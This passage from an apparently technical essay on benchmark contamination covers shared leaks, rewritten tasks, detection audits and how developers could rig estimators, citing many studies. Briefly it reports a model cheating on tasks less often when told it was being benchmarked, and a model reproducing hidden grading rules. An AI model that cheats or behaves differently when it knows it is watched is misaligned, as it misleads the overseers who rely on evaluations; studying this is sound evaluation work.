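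For the seven benchmarks in the opening example, this approach would give an average effect of 2.6 with a standard error of 1.2, and a prediction interval for another benchmark of about −4 to 9. This summary is less misleading than a median of 0, and the wide interval would prompt the developer to look for an explanation. Adding the benchmark's subject to the model would then account for all the variation.

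The approach does not separate real gains from inflated ones. It assumes that item-specific effects average to zero, but contamination mostly raises scores, so any average inflation would be counted as part of τ. Even in the antidepressant data, the effects on individual items have several possible causes. For example, the drugs can directly disturb sleep and appetite, which worsens the ratings for those symptoms without making the patient more depressed.

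### Practice on the form of a test

A gain can be hard to classify even when its cause is known. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for practices that use knowledge of a test during training. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data because many benchmarks use that format, without including any test items. The researchers do not consider this malpractice, unlike training on the test itself.

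Such preparation can be less obvious than a set of practice questions, because a developer can instead choose ordinary documents with the benchmark in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A classifier scores every document in the corpus, and by default the developer keeps only the highest-scoring ones, up to 10% of the text.

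One reason to count the resulting gain as capability is that knowledge is of little use to a model that cannot express it in the form a task requires. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model in training could retrieve the same facts in different kinds of question. It could do so in sentence completion by about 70,000 training steps and in multiple choice by 99,000, but in multiple-choice questions with a negation only by 868,000. Training that teaches the model to answer negated questions earlier helps users who ask them. Real work also has recurring forms, and a model that has practised fixing bugs in large software projects may have learned something that customers will pay for.

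The main argument for counting the gain as inflation is that it can disappear when models are equally prepared for the test. Newer models appear to score higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with the same amount of pre-training computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for training on the test task by giving every model the same additional training on relevant tasks. Old and new models then followed the same relation between computation and accuracy. If brief additional training lets an older model match a newer one, crediting the newer model's advantage to better pre-training would be misleading.

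Practice may also teach a procedure that works only on very similar tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks that measures whether AI agents learn from experience, warns that agents may improve by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure needed in the test. It therefore spreads individual rules across five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks.

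The earlier definition of the true effect counts whatever would reappear on a new benchmark of the same capability, but it leaves the format of that benchmark open, and the effect can depend on the format. Suppose a training change raises knowledge by 2 units, and practice with multiple-choice questions adds another 5 on every test in that format. A new multiple-choice test would show a gain of 7, while a new open-ended test would show a gain of 2.

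The median is 7 with four multiple-choice benchmarks and three open-ended ones, but 2 with three multiple-choice and four open-ended. Each set satisfies the majority rule under one definition of capability and violates it under the other. The estimator returns whichever gain is more common among the chosen benchmarks, which may have nothing to do with what the developer wants to know.

A company that will use the model as released to answer multiple-choice questions should count all 7 units. If it will first train the model on its own tasks, it should expect an advantage closer to 2, because that training would give either version the practice. A researcher deciding whether a new mix of pre-training data taught the model more facts should also use the 2-unit figure. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish testing models as released, which shows how ready they are for use, from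 testing them after equal training, which shows what they could achieve.

To measure the second figure more directly than with a median, a developer can give the models with and without the training change the same practice on each benchmark's task, then compare their scores again. If the gap on the multiple-choice tests falls from 7 units to 2, the other 5 came from preparation that the comparison model lacked. This may not remove an advantage from leaked test items, because practice on other questions does not give the comparison model the answers that the first model has memorised.

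## Contamination that benchmarks share

The plurality rule can recover the true effect from three clean benchmarks out of seven if the inflated ones all imply different effects. But one cause can inflate several benchmarks by the same amount, and those benchmarks then agree as closely as clean ones do. There is good experimental evidence for some of these shared causes and very little for others.

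### How one cause reaches several benchmarks

Benchmarks often take their questions from the same sources. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. According to *CITER* (2025), these competitions include the AMC and the AIME, two American contests that are also used as benchmarks. A website that publishes old contest papers with solutions can therefore leak items from all three benchmarks.

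Some benchmarks are subsets of older ones. *Figure It Out* (2025) lists MATH-500, a widely used selection of 500 problems from MATH. A leak of MATH is therefore also a leak of MATH-500.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for such leaks in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it completed the rest word for word. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size.

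| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The three benchmarks that Qwen could complete all draw on the AMC and AIME. Qwen could not complete any of AIME 2025, which comes from the same contest but is newer. Benchmarks with a common source may therefore share a leak only if their items are old enough. The AIME figures are rough, since 20% of AIME 2024 is six problems.

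An old leak like this cancels out when the developer subtracts one training run's score from the other's only if it raised both scores equally, and a training change can make memorised answers easier to retrieve. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning in which a coin toss decided each reward. Its score on MATH-500 still rose noticeably, while Llama's either hardly changed or fell. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Because random rewards carry no information about mathematics, Wu and colleagues conclude that they mainly helped Qwen recall what it had memorised. A developer who searched only the new training data for test items could miss this kind of inflation, which could affect every benchmark that leaked during pre-training.

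Part of Qwen's gain came from the answer format. A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers around each question and answer in a conversation. Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 when the questions came in the official template. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score they already had without the template. A developer who uses one template for seven benchmarks may see all seven scores rise because the model has learned the template. Learning the template can count as capability for some purposes, but the gain would be misleading for a user who never uses it.

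The template is one setting of the harness, the software that runs a test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that even a score free of contamination can be impossible to interpret if nobody reports the harness. Documented cases of a shared grader or scaffold inflating scores on several benchmarks are hard to find, but either could plausibly do so. If one language model grades all the benchmarks and gives long answers higher scores, a training change that makes answers longer will raise every score. If a scaffold has web access, an agent may find published answers during the test, so a training change that improves its web search could raise scores on many public benchmarks at once.

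Developers also train models on text written by other models, some of which were themselves trained on test questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that such text can still contain clues to the answers after a developer has removed the exact questions. The paper does not measure this effect, but there is experimental evidence for part of the claim. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. They mixed 500 duplicates into 9,500 ordinary training examples and tested the model on the other half of MuSR. In three models, scores on that half were 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the duplicates. (For one of the three, Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model's score fell during training.)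 Scores on a benchmark made from the second half would therefore have been inflated even though none of its own items had leaked.

It is less clear how far such gains spread beyond a single benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 only on duplicates of MuSR items, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, but not on TrueDetective, a related test. This is weak evidence that the gain stayed within MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout. In programming, however, training on duplicates of MBPP items raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the unseen half of MBPP and from 55.3% to 67.0% on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises.

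A developer who checked the MBPP gain against HumanEval would have found an even larger gain there. The training may have taught the model some real programming or covered material that the two tests share, and agreement between the two scores doesn't show which.

Finally, a developer may tune for a whole published suite. In an extreme case from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, researchers fine-tuned a model on three copies of six entire benchmarks plus 10,000 clean examples. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. The gain was zero on AMC 2023 and between 8 and 18 points on the other five. Little of this gain is likely to be real improvement, since the contaminated model had fewer clean examples. The median gain was still 10.7 points, almost the same as the average of 10.8, because taking the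 median does not remove inflation that affects nearly every benchmark.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its results on all behavioural tests may shift together. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which the model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when it was told that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

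### Rewritten tasks

A developer who suspects a leak may rewrite the benchmark and test the model again. Singh's LeakScale experiment suggests that scores on the rewritten benchmark can still be inflated.

Each LeakScale task has a private fact that links an arbitrary key, shown in the task, to one of the four candidate values. Half the 2,048 task families use SQL, and the other half use Python.

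Singh trained two complementary adapters (add-on modules) for each model and language. Both received the same background material, but Singh showed each family's link to exactly one of them. Comparing the two on the same tasks rules out the explanation that the leaked tasks were easier.

Singh tested each family in three versions:

1. the original task;
2. a paraphrase;
3. a structurally altered version, with new names for the tables, columns or data fields.

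Two models answered every version 16 times in each of three states (with one adapter, with the other and with neither), giving 589,824 answers. The table shows how many percentage points exposure added to accuracy.

| Model and language | Original | Paraphrase | Altered structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
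| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Paraphrasing removed almost none of the inflation. Altering the structure removed about half of it in one case, 61% in another, and none in the other two.

A rewritten benchmark may therefore not provide independent evidence. Suppose the true effect is 2 and a leak inflates the original benchmark's estimate by 3, to 5. If the rewritten version keeps all of the inflation, it also gives 5, and the two benchmarks agree on the wrong answer. If it keeps half, it gives 3.5, which no longer matches the original's estimate but is still too high and can still pull the median up.

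The tasks are artificial, which limits this conclusion. All three versions of a task keep the same key and correct value, so a model that has memorised the link between them can use it directly. Rewriting a mathematics problem with different numbers also changes the answer, which should make a memorised answer useless. LeakScale cannot show how much inflation would remain after such a rewrite.

Memory is also easier to distinguish from skill with private answers than with real tests, where a model can solve many problems without a leak and a leaked solution may teach it a method that works elsewhere. The effect sizes do not carry over to accidental leaks, because each adapter saw every link 64 times. Singh notes that the experiment measures deliberate exposure late in training rather than natural contamination from the web. It also used only one adapter for each combination of model, language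 and half of the families, so the confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

### When the inflated benchmarks agree

Suppose four of the seven benchmarks belong to one suite, and practice problems for that suite inflate all four by 3. The loadings are all 1 and the true effect is 2, so the implied effects are

2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5

The median and the largest agreeing group both give 5, and the majority rule passes its falsification test. The plurality rule fails here only because the four inflated benchmarks agree with each other.

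The developer would at least see two groups, and might discover that all the benchmarks in one of them came from the same suite. A cause that reaches every benchmark leaves no such clue. Take the earlier example in which the implied effects were 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 and 10, and suppose that practice with a common answer format adds 1 to all of them:

3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 9, 11

Both estimators now give 3, which is 50% too high. Five benchmarks agree exactly, and the other two look like ordinary cases of direct optimisation, so the developer would probably discard those two and report 3 with confidence.

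### Why agreement cannot reveal a common shift

No test of agreement could have found the error. As with the test items that Chen and colleagues studied, adding a constant c to τ and subtracting cλ_j from every inflation leaves the observed changes as they were:

d_j = λ_j τ + b_j = λ_j (τ + c) + (b_j − c λ_j)

An agreement test uses only the observed changes and the loadings, so it must give the same result for both accounts. More test questions do not help, because they only measure the same d_j more precisely.

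In the example, all the loadings are 1 and c is 1.

| Benchmarks | Observed change | Inflation if the true effect is 2 | Inflation if the true effect is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 | 8 |

The first account is correct, and in it no benchmark is clean. The majority and plurality rules both select the second account, in which five benchmarks are clean, because they rely on enough of the inflations being zero, which is not the case here.

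Comparing implied effects across benchmarks fails to reveal shared inflation only if the inflation on each benchmark is proportional to its loading. Suppose the true effect is 2, the five clean benchmarks have loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and the training change also inflates every observed score change by 1. Dividing each observed change by its loading then gives implied effects of 3, 3.25, 2.83, 4 and 3. If the scores were precise enough, the disagreement among these values would reveal a problem, but none of them would equal the true effect.

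Inflation proportional to the loadings is still plausible. If familiarity with a format makes every benchmark easier by c capability units, the log-odds on each benchmark rise by c times its slope in the model of Ho and colleagues. That slope is the loading λ_j, so the inflation is exactly cλ_j.

Better confidence intervals do not correct for a shift that benchmarks share. Guo (2021), in *Causal Inference with Invalid Instruments*, developed intervals that remain reliable when a procedure mistakes slightly invalid instruments for valid ones. The method searches for values of the effect at which enough instruments could be valid. It still assumes a version of the majority or plurality rule, so a shared shift would move the whole interval away from the true effect.

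To detect a common shift, the developer needs information from outside these scores, such as a benchmark that the shared cause could not have affected. A private test set may not be enough. *Benchmark Contamination* argues that keeping a test private removes only one source of inflation. If the private test uses the same template and grader as the public ones, it can share any inflation that the template or grader causes.

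### The same problem in genetics

Geneticists face a similar problem, which they call correlated pleiotropy. It arises when variants affect a confounder.

Suppose several variants increase a person's taste for salty snacks. The snacks raise body mass index, and their salt raises blood pressure directly. In invented numbers, each extra daily snack adds 0.2 units of body mass index and, through its salt, 0.3 millimetres of mercury of blood pressure. If the true effect of body mass index on blood pressure is 0.5 millimetres per unit, the increase in body mass index adds another 0.1 millimetres. The total is 0.4 millimetres, so the ratio estimate is 0.4/0.2, or 2.

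A variant that leads people to eat two extra snacks a day doubles both numbers, so its ratio is also 2. All the variants that act only through snacking therefore give the same wrong ratio, however strongly they affect snacking. In the notation for instruments, π_j is proportional to γ_j across these variants, just as b_j was proportional to λ_j under a common shift. If these variants outnumber the valid ones, both the median and the plurality rule will give 2.

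Other variants may affect weight by unrelated biological routes and so still give 0.5. A developer may be worse off, because a single template or batch of synthetic data can affect every benchmark in use. But the developer can rerun the training change without the suspect data. Geneticists cannot remove a gene's second function, although they can look for variants that lack it.

### The odds of a clean majority

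Shared causes also make a clean majority less likely, even if each benchmark's own risk of contamination stays the same. Suppose a developer uses nine benchmarks, each with a 0.3 probability of being contaminated. A clean majority requires at least five to be clean.

If each of nine benchmarks independently has a 30% chance of being contaminated, the probability that a majority are clean is 90%. If the benchmarks instead form three families of three, and a leak contaminates either all of a family or none of it, a clean majority requires at least two clean families. The probability of that is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. If a single cause contaminates either all nine benchmarks or none, the probability of a clean majority is 70%.

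Shared contamination hurts the plurality rule more. The table covers the case where scores are precise, separate leaks imply different effects, and a shared leak makes every benchmark it reaches imply the same wrong effect.

| How contamination spreads | Majority of benchmarks clean | Clean group is the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | over 99.9% |
| In three families of three | 78% | 78% |
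| From one cause to all nine | 70% | 70% |

The plurality rule needs only two clean benchmarks when leaks are independent, because no two inflated benchmarks agree. If the benchmarks fall into three families, a single clean family only ties with each of the other two, so the plurality rule has no advantage over the majority rule.

The plurality rule regains most of its advantage if a shared leak inflates each benchmark by a different amount. One clean family of three is then enough, and the probability of success is 97%. Such uneven inflation is a realistic possibility, since the fine-tuning set that contained six benchmarks raised their scores by 0 to 18 points. The rule is most vulnerable to causes that affect benchmarks equally, such as a common answer format.

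Adding benchmarks from the same families does not make a clean majority more likely. The probability rises to 95% with fifteen independent benchmarks, but it is still 78% with fifteen in three families of five. The additional scores do reduce random noise, and they make the agreement look more convincing.

These figures assume that contamination is the exception. If each benchmark instead has a 0.6 probability of contamination, sharing makes a clean majority more likely, but still less likely than not. The chance is 27% with independent leaks, 35% with three families and 40% with a single cause.

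### What counts as one benchmark

The majority rule's requirement depends on what the developer counts as one benchmark. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has questions in 57 subjects. Suppose a leak inflates the scores in every subject, so that each implies an effect of 5, while six other benchmarks are clean and imply 2. If MMLU counts as one benchmark, six of the seven estimates are 2, so the median is 2. If each subject counts separately, 57 of the 63 estimates are 5, so the median is 5.

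The developer could get either answer from the same test results, so the developer should fix the count before looking at the scores and base it on the number of separate ways contamination could occur. If a single leaked file would expose all 57 subjects, those subjects should together count as one vote.

We can group the benchmarks into families, take the median implied effect within each family, and then take the median of those medians. In the example with implied effects of 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the four inflated benchmarks came from one suite. If the other three are unrelated to one another, the four family medians are 2, 2, 2 and 5, and their median is 2. If the three clean benchmarks also form a family, the only family medians are 2 and 5, and their median is 3.5, which is wrong.

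Giving each family one vote helps most when the families differ in size. Suppose nine benchmarks consist of one family of five and four unrelated benchmarks that each count as a family, and each family has a 0.3 probability of contamination. If every benchmark has a vote, the large family always decides the outcome, and the chance of a clean majority is 70%. If every family has one vote, at least three of the five families must be clean, and the chance rises to 84%. With three families of equal size, both voting rules give the same result.

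Identifying the families is the hard part. Records of where the questions came from, when they became public, and which format and grader each test uses are a better guide than whether the benchmarks' implied effects tended to rise and fall together across earlier training changes. Three coding benchmarks may move together because they measure the same skill or because they share a leak, and a developer can't tell which from the scores.

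Contamination detectors may add some evidence that benchmarks share contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a detector that gives scores near 100% to datasets a model trained on directly. Some datasets the model never saw score as high as 60% because the training data included closely related text. Two benchmarks that both score highly for this reason may share a source.

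Families can also overlap. AIME 2025 comes from the same contest as AIME 2024 but was too new to have leaked with it, and it may still share an answer format with MATH-500. No single grouping describes all of these connections. Two causes together can make the majority rule fail, even if neither would alone. Suppose the true effect is 2, a leaked source adds 3 to three of the seven benchmarks, and a common format adds 2 to two others. The implied effects are 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each cause affects fewer than half of the benchmarks, but together they affect five of the seven. The median is 4, and the most common value is 5.

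## Whether most benchmarks are clean in practice

The examples so far used a contamination probability of 0.3 or 0.6 for each benchmark. If leaks are independent, a clean majority is likely at 0.3 and unlikely at 0.6, so it matters which figure is closer to the truth.

### Benchmarks that developers report

Ho and colleagues, whose capability model can supply the loadings, also used that model to look for gaming. They asked whether AI models appear more capable on the benchmarks that companies optimise for than on others.

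Outsiders don't know which benchmarks developers optimised for, so the researchers used public reporting as a stand-in. They labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had ever publicly reported a score on it. The other benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine optimised-for benchmarks, which they compared with the ten others that had scores for the most models.

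The researchers fitted the capability model to each group of benchmarks separately, which gave every AI model two capability estimates. Two fits have different units and zero points unless they share a benchmark, so the researchers placed one benchmark in both groups. They repeated this with each benchmark in turn as the shared one and averaged the results.

Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. The researchers split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark, to see how large a gap chance would produce. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so gaps of this size were fairly common in random splits.

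This is somewhat reassuring, because the gap should have been larger if companies had heavily inflated most of the benchmarks they report and left the others alone. But the test would not detect inflation common to both groups, such as a gain from training on a shared answer format.

The label is also crude, covering 26 of the 41 benchmarks on the researchers' list, including a private version of the mathematics test FrontierMath. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 416 candidate test sets in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. With so many tests in use, a reported score is weak evidence that a company trained for that test, and a company can tune for a test without reporting the score. Both kinds of mislabelling tend to shrink the gap.

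Restricting the set to recent benchmarks removed 17 of the 26 that had been optimised for, including MMLU, the arithmetic test GSM8K and the science test OpenBookQA. These three have had years to leak into training data.

Even a correct average gap would not show whether the majority rule holds. If three of the nine optimised-for benchmarks were inflated by 0.36 units and the other six were clean, the average inflation would be 0.12 units and the rule would hold among the nine. If all nine were inflated by 0.12 units, the average would be the same but the rule would fail.

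### Leaks in widely used tests

Evidence about individual benchmarks is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have only been pre-trained, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. A question counted as leaked only if the complete question, its options or context, and the reference answer all matched.

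| Share of test questions leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Benchmarks with at least 5% leaked | 1 of 19 | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 | 8 of 19 |

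(The last row omits WinoGrande, whose sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model can produce one from the other without having memorised it.)

Fewer than half of the benchmarks exceed the 5% mark for any model, but such strict matching misses a lot of memorisation. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with more thorough tests, probably because a match requires the exact reference program. But a model that has memorised HumanEval has an advantage on both benchmarks.

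The researchers also recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's and Hy3's averages fell by only 1.5 and 1.3 points. This correction overstates the effect of the leaks it detects, because a model could have answered some of those questions correctly without the leak.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured inflation more directly. It used a language model to turn each test problem into a small program that generates new versions with different numbers and names and calculates their answers. It then compared 16 models' scores on the original problems and the new versions.

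After the problems were rewritten, average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, and all 16 models did worse. The fall was about half as large on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K or on Beyond-AIME, a hard but less widely circulated test, which suggests that rewriting did not make the problems harder. With the illustrative slope of 1.5 used earlier, the fall on AIME 2024 corresponds to 0.56 capability units, or about a year of frontier progress.

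GSM8K is one of the most widely circulated tests, yet these models gained nothing measurable from knowing its particular questions. The majority rule concerns score inflation, which can be close to zero on a leaked test if models can already solve the problems. But if a test is easy for every model, a real improvement can raise scores only slightly.

Two 2024 studies made similar comparisons. *NitiBench+* (2026), which introduces a Thai legal benchmark, describes one in which several model families did worse on GSM1k, a private rebuild of GSM8K, than on the original. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the other, in which some of 20 models scored up to 16 points higher on a public test than on its private counterpart. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

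Contamination led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, two years after it released the coding benchmark. Models must fix real bugs from public software projects, and hidden tests check the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

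The second reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. A model that has seen the original fix can pass such a test where an equally able model fails, so these flaws increase the effect of leaks on scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Broken tasks are a quality problem rather than contamination, but they make the replacement a poor measure of capability too.

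*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models rely on familiarity with SWE-bench Verified. The researchers reworded the tasks, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what the software did. Four models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes did not lower success on tasks created after the models' release, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall.

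Contamination can also change from one model version to the next. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two Moonshot models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output while solving the task included what appeared to be hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions. This happened on only one task with the earlier Kimi K3. The counts are approximate because an automatic judge made them, but the newer version's score is probably more inflated.

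When a training corpus is open, researchers can search it for leaked benchmark items instead of inferring leaks from a model's behaviour. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for four benchmarks. Besides the duplicates of CodeForces and MBPP items, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in data used for reinforcement learning, which the Olmo team has since fixed. They found no duplicates of MuSR, but they searched only 1% of the pre-training data.

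Some newer benchmarks look cleaner. *GIM* (2026) estimated the abilities of 47 model configurations separately from the benchmark's public and private questions, and the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97. No model stood out as doing better on the public questions than on the private ones. But if question difficulty was estimated from the same models, inflation shared by all of them would have made the public questions look easier without raising the ability estimates.

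*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, found gaps of −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points between models' scores on public and private tasks. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public tasks, and open-source models scored 3.8 points higher. The public tasks may be easier, which would explain a gap but not why its size differs between developers. Because it covers so few models from each developer, the paper treats the pattern as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination.

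These studies do not reliably show what share of benchmarks are clean overall. Signs of a problem appeared on 8 of 19 benchmarks for the worst base model, 2 of 4 in the VeRA comparison and 3 of 4 in the Olmo search. But each study defined the problem differently, and researchers tend to examine tests they already suspect. The evidence of problems is strongest for old, public and popular tests. A developer whose seven benchmarks are all of that kind should not assume that most are clean.

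When a developer compares two training runs that start from the same base model, the effects of any benchmark data that had already leaked into that model can cancel out. An outsider comparing models from two companies can't rely on this.

### Audits that find nothing

Auditing each benchmark with a contamination detector may not reliably show whether most are clean. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) found that only 201 of 335 such evaluations gave the correct result. One method raised false alarms when the comparison questions differed in kind from the test questions. Another often missed contamination because benchmarks contain too few questions.

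Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how the number of questions limits an audit. Suppose a detector gives each question a score, and the average score of questions the model has seen differs from that of unseen questions by e standard deviations. With m questions and a 5% rate of false alarms, the smallest leaked share that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

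2.486 / (e √m)

To see how e depends on the kind of leak, they trained a small language model on 200 questions, repeating each four times. After subtracting the gap in a model trained without the questions, they found a difference of 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. Training on the answers alone produced no detectable difference. Putting these values into the formula gives the following limits for a benchmark of 500 questions and for one the size of a year's AIME.

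| What leaked | 500 questions | 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 11% | 45% |
| Paraphrases | 16% | 65% |
| Shuffled copies | 25% | not detectable |
| Answers only | not detectable | not detectable |

Leaks below these limits can still matter. If a model would otherwise score 60%, a leak of 11% of the questions could add up to 4.4 points, more than the true gain of 4 in the first example. The formula also overstates the chance of detecting a leak in short tests. In nine settings that passed their validity checks, Shihab and colleagues ran audits with the number of questions the formula gave for an 80% chance of detection. The actual chance ranged from 1% to 74%.

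An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. Suppose a developer puts the probability of contamination at 50%, and the audit has a 30% chance of detecting contamination if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. A negative result lowers the probability of contamination only to 42%.

Shihab and colleagues also derived a certificate that gives a lower bound on the leaked share without assuming much about the detector. A positive bound is trustworthy evidence of a leak, but a bound of zero doesn't show that a benchmark is clean, because it is consistent with any leaked share. With 512 questions, the bound was zero in every case, including those with leaks. They calculated that certifying a leaked share of 10% to 20% would take roughly 3,500 to 79,000 questions in each comparison group.

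All these methods need comparison questions, some that the model has definitely seen and some that it has not. Outside auditors of a closed model generally have neither. Companies could publish the results of their own searches, but *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites an October 2024 survey in which only 9 of 30 prominent models came with information about overlap between training and test data.

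A company's search can miss leaks too. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed about 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

### Developers who respond to the estimator

Developers, unlike genes, can respond to the choice of estimator. If an outside organisation published estimates of each new model's improvement, companies would have a reason to find out which benchmarks it used and how it combined them. Even inside a company, a team may want its training change to look successful.

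In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of manipulation using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. They treated models as candidates and tasks as voters, so training on a task's test data resembles bribing a voter. For each model in a ranking, they calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on for the model to rank first. They assumed that this training raises the model's score on each of those tasks to 100% and changes no other score.

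They applied this to two suites: BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with scores for 4,507 models, and MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models. They compared four ways of ranking:

- by a model's mean score across tasks;
- by its median score;
- by pairwise majority, where the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks;
- by mean win rate, the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged over tasks.

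The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

| Ranking rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |

The median is harder to manipulate than the mean on MMLU, but slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard. With the mean, a developer gains most from the tasks on which the model does worst, since those scores can rise the most. With the median, the developer has to raise the scores on enough tasks above the best rival's median, and raising them further doesn't help.

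Strong models can reach first place by training on fewer tasks. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would put 14% of the models first under the mean and 9% under the median. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figure is about 1% under both rules. Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they solved both real examples exactly with standard software.

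These numbers do not apply directly to estimating the effect of a training change. A small manipulation may not put a model at the top of a ranking, because the model must overtake every rival, but it can still bias an effect estimate. If a developer heavily inflates five of 24 equally noisy benchmarks, the median implied effect moves to about the 63rd percentile of the clean estimates, roughly a third of a standard error too high. Mean win rate cannot replace the median here because it uses only the order of the models, not the size of the improvement.

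A developer who knows the estimator can also make inflated benchmarks agree. Suppose the true effect is 2, and accidental leaks have left seven benchmarks with implied effects of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 9. Both the median and the largest agreeing group give 2. If the developer now tunes three of the clean benchmarks until each implies 5, the values become

2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5, 9

Both estimators give 5, although the developer targeted fewer than half of the benchmarks.

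One reply is that training on half a suite is expensive and easy to notice. Gordienko and colleagues argue similarly that the cost and the chance of detection rise with the number of datasets a developer must train on. They also acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer, since leaked data may raise a score only partly and may harm performance on other tasks.

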